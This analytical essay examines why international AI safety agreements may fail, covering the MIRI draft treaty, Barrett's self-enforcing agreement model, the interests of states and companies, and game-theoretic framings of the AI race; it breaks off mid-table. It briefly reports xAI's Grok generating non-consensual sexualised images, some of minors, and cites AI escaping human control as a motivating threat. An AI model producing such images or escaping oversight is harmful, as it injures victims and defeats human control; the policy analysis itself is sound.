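# Why international AI safety agreements may fail: competing interests, non-compliant powers and rogue actors

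## The argument and its premises

An international AI safety regime is the set of rules, bodies and practices through which states would jointly limit dangerous AI development or use. It can rest on a treaty or a looser agreement. So far, governments have mostly set up voluntary commitments and broad principles. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published proposals for something firmer, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Proponents worry about dangers that include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. They think national laws alone would not be enough, because the harm would cross borders and competing states may neglect safety.

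A simple argument against all such proposals is that many states with competing interests would have to agree, that a major power might refuse or cheat, and that a single rogue actor might do the forbidden work even if every large government complied. A major power here means a state that can build frontier AI (the most capable general systems of the day) by itself and that others cannot coerce without unacceptable losses. At present, the United States and China fit this definition. A rogue actor is a smaller state, a company, a group or an individual that pursues forbidden AI work regardless of the regime's rules.

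### What a regime would have to do

A state that joins an agreement is a party to it, and any other state is a non-party. Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means doing what it requires after joining. A state may join and then cheat, or stay out and still follow the rules, as Taiwan does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Defection means acting against an agreement for one's own gain, whether by staying out, cheating in secret, breaking it openly or withdrawing.

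Most proposals try to limit AI by limiting compute, the computing power that goes into it. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and compute requires physical chips, which inspectors can count. Developers measure the size of a training run (the process that sets a model's internal parameters) in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the chips carry out. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties from 10^25 FLOP.

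One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft agreement with commentary. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. Further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect is capped at 10^23 FLOP.

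These limits are below the amount of compute developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute every year.

The draft also limits chips, measured in H100-equivalents after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. This supports the limit on training, because someone who stays within the chip limit can break the training limit only very slowly, unless they secretly link several small clusters. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so at the same speed they would need about two years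 to reach 10^24. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms and bars non-parties from receiving AI chips. Its response to violations starts with diplomacy and sanctions and allows for harsher measures.

An Executive Council governs the arrangement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. It makes new decisions by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body beneath it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It had the same compute limits, but its council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and would decide mostly by majority.

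The change affects enforcement, meaning whatever makes a violator stop or makes violation not worthwhile. On the fifteen-seat council, a majority could order a challenge inspection (a visit to a site another party finds suspicious) even if the United States or China objected. On the two-seat council, approving an inspection appears to need both votes, so either power could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two powers also monitor each other independently through their own intelligence services. They expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their interests, and a council that can outvote a major power gives that power a reason to stay away.

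### Four premises

The argument that such a regime must fail has four premises.

1. Any one sufficiently capable actor outside the regime can cause the harm that the regime exists to prevent.
2. Interests differ, so at least one such actor gains from staying out or cheating.
3. The other states cannot detect the violation in time.
4. The other states cannot make a violator stop, even once they have detected it.

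The conclusion is that the regime fails. Many who make the argument add that states expecting this failure will not join, since they would face the disadvantages of restraint without becoming safer.

The argument does not need all four premises. If one actor is enough and some actor wants to defect, the regime will fail if either detection or enforcement fails. Between the wars, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. A defender who accepts those two premises must therefore show that detection and enforcement both work. The premises also depend on each other. Whether an actor gains by cheating depends partly on how likely the others are to catch it and how they would respond, so better detection makes defection less attractive.

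The claim that one actor is enough is strongest for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who builds it, anywhere, threatens everyone, and conclude that this must not happen "even once". The claim is weaker for AI-assisted cyberattacks. A single attacker can do great damage, but the total damage grows with the number of attackers, so a regime that kept the tools from most of them would do some good.

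*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, makes the fullest recent case that states gain by defecting from AI agreements. Frontier AI improves a state's intelligence work, cyber operations and military logistics, so a state that holds back while its rivals continue loses security as well as income. Koonin adds that domestic pressure against restraint is stronger for AI than it ever was for nuclear weapons, because doctors, farmers and software developers all stand to gain from better AI, and that few governments could resist them for long.

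Others doubt that the gain is real. An essay in Lawfare, an American journal of law and national security, objects that an AI race has no end short of conquest, and that the leader's discoveries soon leak to those behind. Scher and colleagues think governments would be willing to halt if they understood how dangerous superintelligence is. Much therefore depends on what each government believes. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everybody, including its own citizens, has nothing to gain by building it in secret, but one that thinks the danger is overblown sees its rivals' restraint as a chance to get ahead.

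Koonin compares detecting dangerous AI with detecting nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs enrichment plants or reactors, and materials that inspectors can weigh and trace. From outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Large stocks of chips are hard to hide, but finished models and ideas are not, so the premise that detection is difficult is weaker for training a new frontier model than for using or modifying an existing one.

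Koonin observes that nuclear non-proliferation worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. This gives some reason to think that pressure could stop a weak state from violating an AI agreement, but much less reason to think it could stop one of the two powers that would have to apply it.

### The major power and the rogue actor

Two different arguments go under the same name, and they need different premises.

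In one version of the argument, the defector is a major power. Its capability is not in doubt, since the United States and China already build frontier AI. Detection matters little if the power refuses to sign, or signs and later withdraws, because it does these things openly. The argument then rests on the claims that this particular government would gain from defecting and that nobody could make it stop.

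Detection matters again when a major power signs an agreement intending to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to do this. They argue that American courts would hold American firms to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored it. They add that China, which is behind in several areas, would benefit from any rule that slowed the leader. They cite German and Soviet cheating on arms treaties as precedent. They infer Beijing's intentions for AI from that record and from China's conduct in trade, and do not cite Chinese plans to violate an AI agreement.

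In the other argument, the defector is a rogue actor, weaker than a major power but hard to find. Enforcement is a smaller problem here, because police can shut down a company or group once they know where it is, and large states can usually put heavy pressure on a small one. The claim about interests is also easy to accept, because only one of thousands of companies and groups has to be reckless or unconvinced of the danger. But this version depends on the full detection premise and on a much bolder claim about capability, that an actor with modest resources can build a dangerous system at all. Scher and colleagues warn that this could become true, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the compute required for a given capability keeps falling as it has.

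Answering one version of the argument may not answer the other. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove the main worry about major powers but would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without policing the rest of the world, the next closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates cover the time needed to reach today's frontier, not how far superintelligence lies beyond it. The next closest actor is also unlikely to be a small group working alone. Scher and colleagues list countries outside their proposed agreement and secret state-backed projects within member countries as the threats that might defeat it.

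The rogue-actor version of the argument also depends on the major-power version. The proposed remedy for rogue actors is worldwide control of chips, which both major powers would need to help run. If the major-power version is sound, that remedy is not available.

### Three senses of failure

"Fail" can mean that states reach no agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that this was the situation in 2025, when neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement in stages.

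Failure can also mean that an agreement comes into force and changes nothing. Koonin comes close to saying this of the climate accords from Kyoto to Paris, since governments signed them while emissions kept rising. But emissions might have risen faster without the accords, so the rise does not prove that they had no effect.

Finally, it can mean that an agreement delays or reduces the harm without preventing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the standard example. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed it, withdrew and acquired them too. Still, analysts generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, and Koonin himself grants that non-proliferation slowed the spread of the bomb.

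If the four premises are true, a regime will not prevent the harm permanently, but it may still delay it. A violator who has to gather chips in secret and work without a community of fellow researchers may need years longer than one who works in the open. This possibility weakens the added claim that states will foresee the failure and refuse to join, because a state might accept substantial burdens in return for a ten-year delay.

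The value of a delay depends on the harm it postpones. The nuclear regime has mostly succeeded even though it failed to stop four states from acquiring weapons. With superintelligence, a single breach could defeat the agreement's purpose, so Scher and colleagues ask for stricter duties than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: parties must help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop development by anyone anywhere. Yet their draft is also a plan for delay, since it would halt development, potentially for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of control. They think a pause of about five years might lower the risk substantially but might also be too short. The regime would therefore succeed if it lasted until the research was done, but nobody knows how long that will take.

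### Who has made the argument, and to what end

The argument is much older than today's AI systems. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast machines with greater-than-human intelligence. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in which he considers whether governments could prevent their arrival. He thought governments could not, even if all of them understood the threat and were terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only leave the advance to someone else.

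The legal scholar John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, called both the renunciation and the regulation of dangerous AI infeasible, and warned that restraint would "empower the worst nations on earth" because AI is so central to military power. He wanted governments to fund "friendly AI" so that a harmless kind would appear before a dangerous one. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, titled his chapter on international control "where every solution stumbles" but still argued for a new global framework, which states would build gradually through closer regulatory cooperation.

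In American policy debate, the argument now serves mainly as a case against treaties. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that illiberal states will refuse to join or will cheat once their security or prosperity is at stake. They add that monitoring would require deep access to models, data and code, which no competitor would grant, and that any limit the United States accepted would let others catch up. They want Washington to keep talking to other governments but sign nothing binding. Nearly all of this is the major-power version of the argument, and it leaves open what Washington should do if the danger comes from the leading country's own systems.

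Koonin shares many of their premises but reaches a milder conclusion. He would give up on preventing frontier development and instead try to shape it, make society more resilient, and hold whoever leads to some standard of transparency. He also notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in a companion paper for the same institution, looked at the same race and called for a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

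Dodge and Hochberg draw the most combative conclusion, that the United States should cut its adversaries off from AI technology and move as fast as it can. This fits poorly with their pessimism about treaties. Their policy assumes that outsiders can keep advanced chips from a large, determined country that does not cooperate. If outsiders can do that to China, a coalition that included China could presumably do it to much smaller states, and the MIRI draft requires little more than that to deal with non-parties.

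Supporters of a strict treaty also base their case on easy access to AI and poor detection, but they treat these as forecasts that an early agreement might keep from coming true, whereas opponents of treaties consider them lasting features of AI. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could within years make monitoring impossible and put superintelligence within reach of terrorists. It concludes that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international ban before that happens. Scher and colleagues reason in the same way when they call for limits on algorithmic research. Even some groups that favour an international slowdown consider it unworkable at present, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians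 Are*, because the United States could not make sure that China was slowing down too.

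## Why many actors with competing interests agree on little

Competing interests make agreement difficult well before any state can break one. States first have to agree on terms and then decide whether to join, and both steps get harder as more states with more varied interests take part. Economists and political scientists have explained why in their work on fisheries, the ozone layer and the climate, and most of their reasoning also applies to AI.

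### Free riding and consensus

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that when a benefit reaches everyone, including those who did nothing to produce it, each member of a large group does better by leaving the work to others. A state free rides on AI safety if it keeps training large models while others hold back. It gains income and military advantage from its models and also benefits from the others' restraint, which leaves fewer dangerous models in the world. Olson thought small groups could overcome the problem, because each member receives a larger share of the benefit and the others notice who has not contributed.

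Free riding explains why states stay out of agreements. The political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", stated in a 1980 book on North-East Atlantic fisheries, explains why the states that do negotiate often end up with weak terms. According to *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006), the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, and that each state calculates the consequences and cares only about its own payoff. If the states also judge a measure purely on its own merits, with no side deals, they can adopt only what the least enthusiastic of them will accept.

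The UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 went much as this law predicts. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed to start negotiating rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. After a week, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Weapons are a harder case than most, because the states that resist limits on them are the ones that expect to use them. But the United States is also one of the two states whose consent a frontier AI regime would need.

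Underdal later narrowed his claim to pivotal parties, the states an agreement cannot do without. Other states can go ahead without a reluctant country that is not pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

Hovi and Sprinz found other limits to the law. Some international bodies decide by majority vote, although a large database of environmental regimes shows unanimity or consensus in 79% of cases. States can also isolate a reluctant party. In the 1980s, members of the European Community compensated Britain's allies in a dispute over pollution from large combustion plants, and Britain, left alone, dropped its opposition even though it had a veto.

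Once a rule exists, a veto can protect it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could veto lifting them. Under the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China decide by consensus, so neither could raise the limit on training compute alone. This protects the limit only while both stay in the agreement, and a party that cannot get a rule relaxed may withdraw. Either country could also veto lowering the limit, which would be necessary as algorithms improve.

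### Barrett's model of a self-enforcing agreement

No authority above states can force them to join a treaty or keep it. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it and no outsider prefers to join or undermine it. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) presents a simple model of how many states such an agreement can include.

Each state chooses whether to exercise restraint. If *z* states do, a state without restraint gets *bz*, and a state with restraint gets *dz − c*, where *c* is what it gives up by exercising restraint. Suppose *c* is 3.5 and *b* and *d* are both 1, so each state's restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Whatever the others do, a state acting alone is better off without restraint, because it keeps 3.5 and loses only 1. If all states reason this way, none exercises restraint and they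 all get 0. If ten states all exercise restraint, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

With a treaty, states first decide whether to join. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, while the outsiders choose individually. Barrett assumes for now that members always keep their word. The payoffs with ten states are as follows.

| States exercising restraint | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other state |
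|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Three members would lose by restraint, so a treaty of three would do nothing. With four members, each gains 0.5. If one of them left, the other three would abandon restraint and everyone would fall back to 0, so all four prefer to stay. An outsider gets 4 and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member, so no outsider joins. The stable agreement therefore has four members, who do worse than the six states that contribute nothing.

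An agreement among all ten states fails because the threat to punish a state for leaving is not credible. If one state leaves, the other nine get 5.5 each if they continue their restraint and 0 if they abandon it to punish the leaver. They therefore continue, and the leaver's payoff rises from 6.5 to 9. The ten could write into the treaty that it lapses as soon as anyone leaves, but the remaining nine could always renegotiate, and would do so because they are better off continuing. The same reasoning applies to every agreement with more than four members.

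In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c/d*, if there are at least that many states. The total number of states does not otherwise affect it, so with 190 states the agreement still has four members. They still get 0.5 each and the outsiders get 4, while universal restraint would give every state 186.5. The stable agreement achieves 40% of the total gain from full cooperation among ten states, but about 2% among 190.

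The model allows large agreements only where there is little to gain from them. In one of Barrett's examples, a state that exercises restraint loses 149 and gives every state, itself included, a gain of 1. Full cooperation among 150 states is stable in this case, but each state's net gain is only 1. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties achieve the least when cooperation is most needed. He had already reached a similarly pessimistic result with two related models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994).

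Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett explains that industrial countries stood to gain so much from a ban that each would have wanted one at home even if no other country followed. The treaty's harder tasks were to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries that hadn't joined. By the same logic, a government that feared superintelligence enough would stop its own developers without a treaty, but none has done so.

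### What changes when the assumptions do

Barrett's model assumes that members keep their promises, but this assumption matters little. The worst a cheating member can do to the others is behave as though it had left, so a threat that keeps states from leaving also keeps them from cheating. However, this reasoning also assumes that every state can see what the others do. A state that trains a forbidden AI model in secret keeps benefiting from the others' restraint until they find out.

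The model also treats all states as identical. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, a 2010 paper that applies this kind of theory to space debris, reports that early studies of identical countries found stable agreements of no more than three members. Later work by Barrett and by the economist Matthew McGinty suggested that countries with unequal costs and benefits could sustain larger agreements. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from Pavlova and de Zeeuw, who let countries differ in both costs and benefits and found that large agreements are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good.

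An AI agreement could easily attract many members, because well over a hundred states have no frontier developer and would give up almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models. Their membership would help keep developers from escaping the rules by moving abroad, but it would not slow the companies already at the frontier. States that value safety highly could do more by paying those that would lose a lot from restraint, though it is hard to imagine what sum would compensate a major power for military inferiority.

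The only penalty in Barrett's basic model is the withdrawal of cooperation. He argues that the Montreal Protocol deterred free riders by threatening trade sanctions, a threat the Kyoto Protocol lacked.

The assumption that each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety may be the one that fits AI worst. If any one builder of superintelligence endangers everyone, safety is a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on whoever contributes least. A state at the frontier then cannot free ride, because continuing its own work would destroy the safety it hoped to enjoy. It would want to hold back if it could be sure that all the others would. Critics who say both that states will free ride and that one defector is enough for catastrophe therefore need a further assumption, such as that governments do not believe in the catastrophe or do not trust each other to avoid it. Barrett's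 calculations fit dangers that add up, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, much better.

### Wide membership or demanding terms

Legal scholars have long observed that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes attributed this to a norm of compliance and thought sanctions largely unnecessary. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because states avoid treaties that would require them to change much. Barrett thought each side could be partly right. States may honour what they sign and still achieve little because they decline to join demanding agreements.

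International agreements on AI have so far attracted many members but required little of them. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain. It acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not oblige them to limit anything. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body can penalise one that breaks its promise. About 60 countries signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 did not produce a binding safety treaty. Other initiatives, such as the OECD's principles and the G7's Hiroshima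 process, are also voluntary.

The summits lost their focus on safety as interest in them grew. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain could set a narrow agenda on frontier risks only while other governments cared little. Once they took an interest, they brought their own priorities, and France dropped the British agenda. This is close to what Underdal's law would predict, except that the participants also came to disagree about the purpose of the talks.

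The United Nations has the widest membership. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence. Governments have no duty to act on the panel's preliminary report, which warned, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

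A week later, representatives of 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). The dialogue gives governments and others a place to talk, and it will meet again in New York in 2027. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, calling agreement among all 193 member states "almost impossible". She wanted smaller groups of countries to go ahead without waiting for the rest. The UN's new AI for Good Global Commission, which includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE, will work on access and trust and has no regulatory role.

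The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a legally binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party can choose how to address risks from private companies, and parties do not have to apply the convention to national security. It does not limit which AI systems anyone may train. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force. A 2026 entry in Longterm Wiki, an unofficial online reference, listed 17 signatories and three ratifications.

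Smaller groups have also formed, but largely on either side of the rivalry that a safety regime would have to bridge. In July 2026, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) announced a new international body. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. An agreement among allies against a rival gives each member something it wants without requiring any of them to stop developing AI.

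Turbov (2026) is more hopeful in *Beyond the AI arms race*. He sees a distributed system of governance emerging from many forums that apply AI to common problems without requiring uniform rules. Such forums may well help countries use AI and learn to work together. They avoid the difficulty Barrett describes because they do not require anyone to give up an advantage.

### What the different actors want

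*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, concludes that geopolitical change, weak institutions and the power of private companies make cooperation on AI "near impossible".

According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by international agreement, because it can regulate them at home and currently prefers to shield them. China cannot accept outside access to its companies' training processes and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Each government hopes that advanced AI will give it a decisive advantage and fears that the other will gain one first. The European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness under pressure from industry and Washington.

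Middle powers, such as Britain, India and Germany, worry most about access to AI. Leicht points out that a country risks losing American chips and models if it annoys Washington, for example by supporting a Chinese proposal or leading a campaign against American companies. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) advises such countries to gain more control over AI, for example by specialising in one part of the supply chain. A country that does this gains bargaining power, but also an industry that it will not want a treaty to harm.

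Developing states mostly want the technology itself. In written submissions before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, Wang and Chen (2026) cite a Chinese member of the UN panel who recommends open-source AI to developing countries because they can adapt it to local needs. A strict safety regime would probably restrict powerful open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. A government that relies on such models could see the restriction as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves.

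The companies that design and make AI chips, chiefly Nvidia in the United States and TSMC in Taiwan, earn more when customers build larger data centres, so a limit on training compute threatens their growth. An agreement could most easily control chip supply through these companies, so it would need the cooperation of firms and governments that might lose a great deal of business.

These interests also change during negotiations. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which officials began as technical consumer-market legislation. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over and reopened compromises the officials had made, and the act almost failed. A treaty would take longer to negotiate and involve more governments, each of which might change its mind about AI several times during the talks.

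### Is cooperation "near impossible"?

Chatham House is less categorical elsewhere in the same paper, where it ends its chapter on the barriers by calling binding coordination "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions". This claim is convincing for a regime that would have to be global, inclusive and enforceable all at once, but many of the barriers matter much less to a narrower agreement. The UN's need for consensus and developing countries' dependence on foreign technology would not prevent the United States and China from making their own deal, and the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI.

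The argument about American incentives is also incomplete. Domestic law can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, so if Washington worried about a dangerous system from a Chinese laboratory, it could have a reason to want an international agreement. Chatham House's argument holds for a government that sees AI mainly as a race to win, but it does not show that a more frightened government would see no use for an agreement.

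Some forms of verification do not require what China is said to refuse. The MIRI draft relies heavily on counting chips and monitoring data centres, which would reveal much less than handing over model weights. Data centre inspections would still be intrusive, and Leicht doubts that even technically sound methods would satisfy two governments so suspicious of each other. But that doubt is about trust, which can change, and the technical obstacle is smaller than Chatham House suggests.

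Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok produced thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour in the winter of 2025–26, some of them of minors. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain and France investigated, and other governments sent demands and warnings. The company then blocked such images only where they were illegal. This case also supports the pessimists, because governments had no channel for a joint response even though hardly any of them defended the images. Each country could at least protect users on its own territory, as Malaysia and Indonesia did, but national bans offer no such protection against a pathogen or an AI system that has escaped human control. Governments would therefore have more reason to act together on those threats.

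Chatham House expects that a crisis could make cooperation possible. It cites cooperation on nuclear safety after Chernobyl, which succeeded partly because the disaster made a cross-border threat impossible to ignore and partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already provided a place to negotiate. Leicht similarly recommends preparing narrow proposals for when governments want them. He notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

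How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Governments can learn from a serious cyberattack and agree on rules before the next one. If the first disaster were a superintelligence beyond human control, there might be no chance to negotiate afterwards. The remaining hope would be that a smaller accident comes first and alarms governments enough to agree on rules.

### Companies as actors in their own right

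Companies decide when to train and release frontier models, and they usually know far more about the technology than the officials who oversee them. Chatham House contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars that large cloud companies invest each year with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to enforce and implement its AI Act. It also reports that the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million by 2025. Commercial competition also rewards secrecy and speed, so even executives who worry about safety have reasons to resist inspections and delays.

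Companies that have tried to restrain themselves face the same problem as Barrett's states. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer promises a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that continue. The change therefore makes commercial sense, and it may be defensible on safety grounds if the company that stops would have been more careful than those that overtake it. But every developer that reasons this way will continue as long as the others do.

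The letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026 called for coordination. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did the same in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which a company can do alone without falling far behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Neither company promised to slow down on its own.

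A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do might accept a common rule. But such promises do not amount to an agreement until someone specifies what counts as slowing down and checks that everyone has done it. Competition law may also be an obstacle, because governments normally forbid rivals to restrict output together. Barrett notes that firms that cannot legally cooperate may be unable to negotiate openly.

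Companies, however, are subject to a higher authority, while states are not. Where cooperation between firms is legal, they can write contracts that courts can enforce, as Barrett also observes. A government can also impose the same limit on every developer in its territory, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by complying. The US government could therefore address competition among American companies without a treaty, but it would need one to address competition between American and Chinese companies.

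### If only a few actors matter

Defenders of an agreement can reply that most of these difficulties arise from counting too many actors. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China. In Underdal's later terms, only those two governments are clearly pivotal, so the objections of more than 190 others need not decide the outcome. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, relays the AI100 project's view that five years of talks on AI safety brought no progress and that rules are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. This view explains why large conferences have failed and suggests that a much smaller negotiation might be enough.

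Barrett's model supports this reply up to a point. When there are only two states and joint restraint benefits both, they can always sustain it, because if either defects, the other is better off stopping too. Suppose that restraint by either the United States or China is worth 2 to each of them, and that a state still gives up 3.5 by restraining itself. Either alone would lose 1.5, but together they would gain 0.5 each, and neither could gain by leaving. If restraint by each were worth only 1, as in the earlier example, the two would lose 1.5 each by acting together, and an agreement would benefit them only if other states joined.

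The reply therefore depends on how much safety two states can achieve by themselves. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the two lead everyone else by a couple of years. If so, an agreement between them could be valuable for that long even if nobody else joined. To make it last longer, they would have to slow down the rest of the world, which would require help from the places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. That group is still far smaller than the UN's membership, and its two largest members would have considerable influence over the others.

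Even a small number of parties may have nothing to agree on. Leicht's main objection to proposals for international AI governance is that their proponents treat it as a coordination problem, in which everyone would gain from the right design, even though the most important governments do not want what is being proposed. If either the US or China expects to gain more from racing than from mutual restraint, limiting the talks to those two will not help.

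The number of states at the frontier of AI may not stay small. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could change the AI race* (Bego, 2026) describes how countries that fear dependence on others are investing in defence technology and their own AI, and argues that this could begin a shift towards a multipolar market. Each new state that reached the frontier could undo an agreement between the first two by refusing to join it.

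## The incentive to break an agreement

Suppose the United States and China have signed an agreement to stop the most dangerous AI development. Those who expect such agreements to fail usually assume that each country would do better by racing ahead, whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if neither raced. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, the case for racing therefore has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists have also described situations in which rivals have good reason to keep an agreement, and the AI race may be one of them.

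### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. Barrett's model of free-riding states is the same game with many players.

In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if sure the other will, and to defect otherwise. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who expects his companion to leave does better by catching a hare alone. Some writers on AI call this a trust dilemma. In another game, restraint is best for each player whatever the other does, so neither needs a promise from the other.

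A single example can produce all three. Suppose an agreement is worth 50 to each of two powers. In a race, the winner gets 100 and the loser 0. A power that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance. A race can also end in catastrophe, in which case nobody wins and each power loses 100. The probability of catastrophe is *q1* if one power races and *q2* if both do. The expected payoffs are then:

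- 100 − 200*q1* for a power that races alone
- −100*q1* for a power that holds back while the other races
- 50 − 150*q2* for each power if both race

| *q1* | *q2* | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 80 | 20 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | −25 | −40 | Stag hunt |
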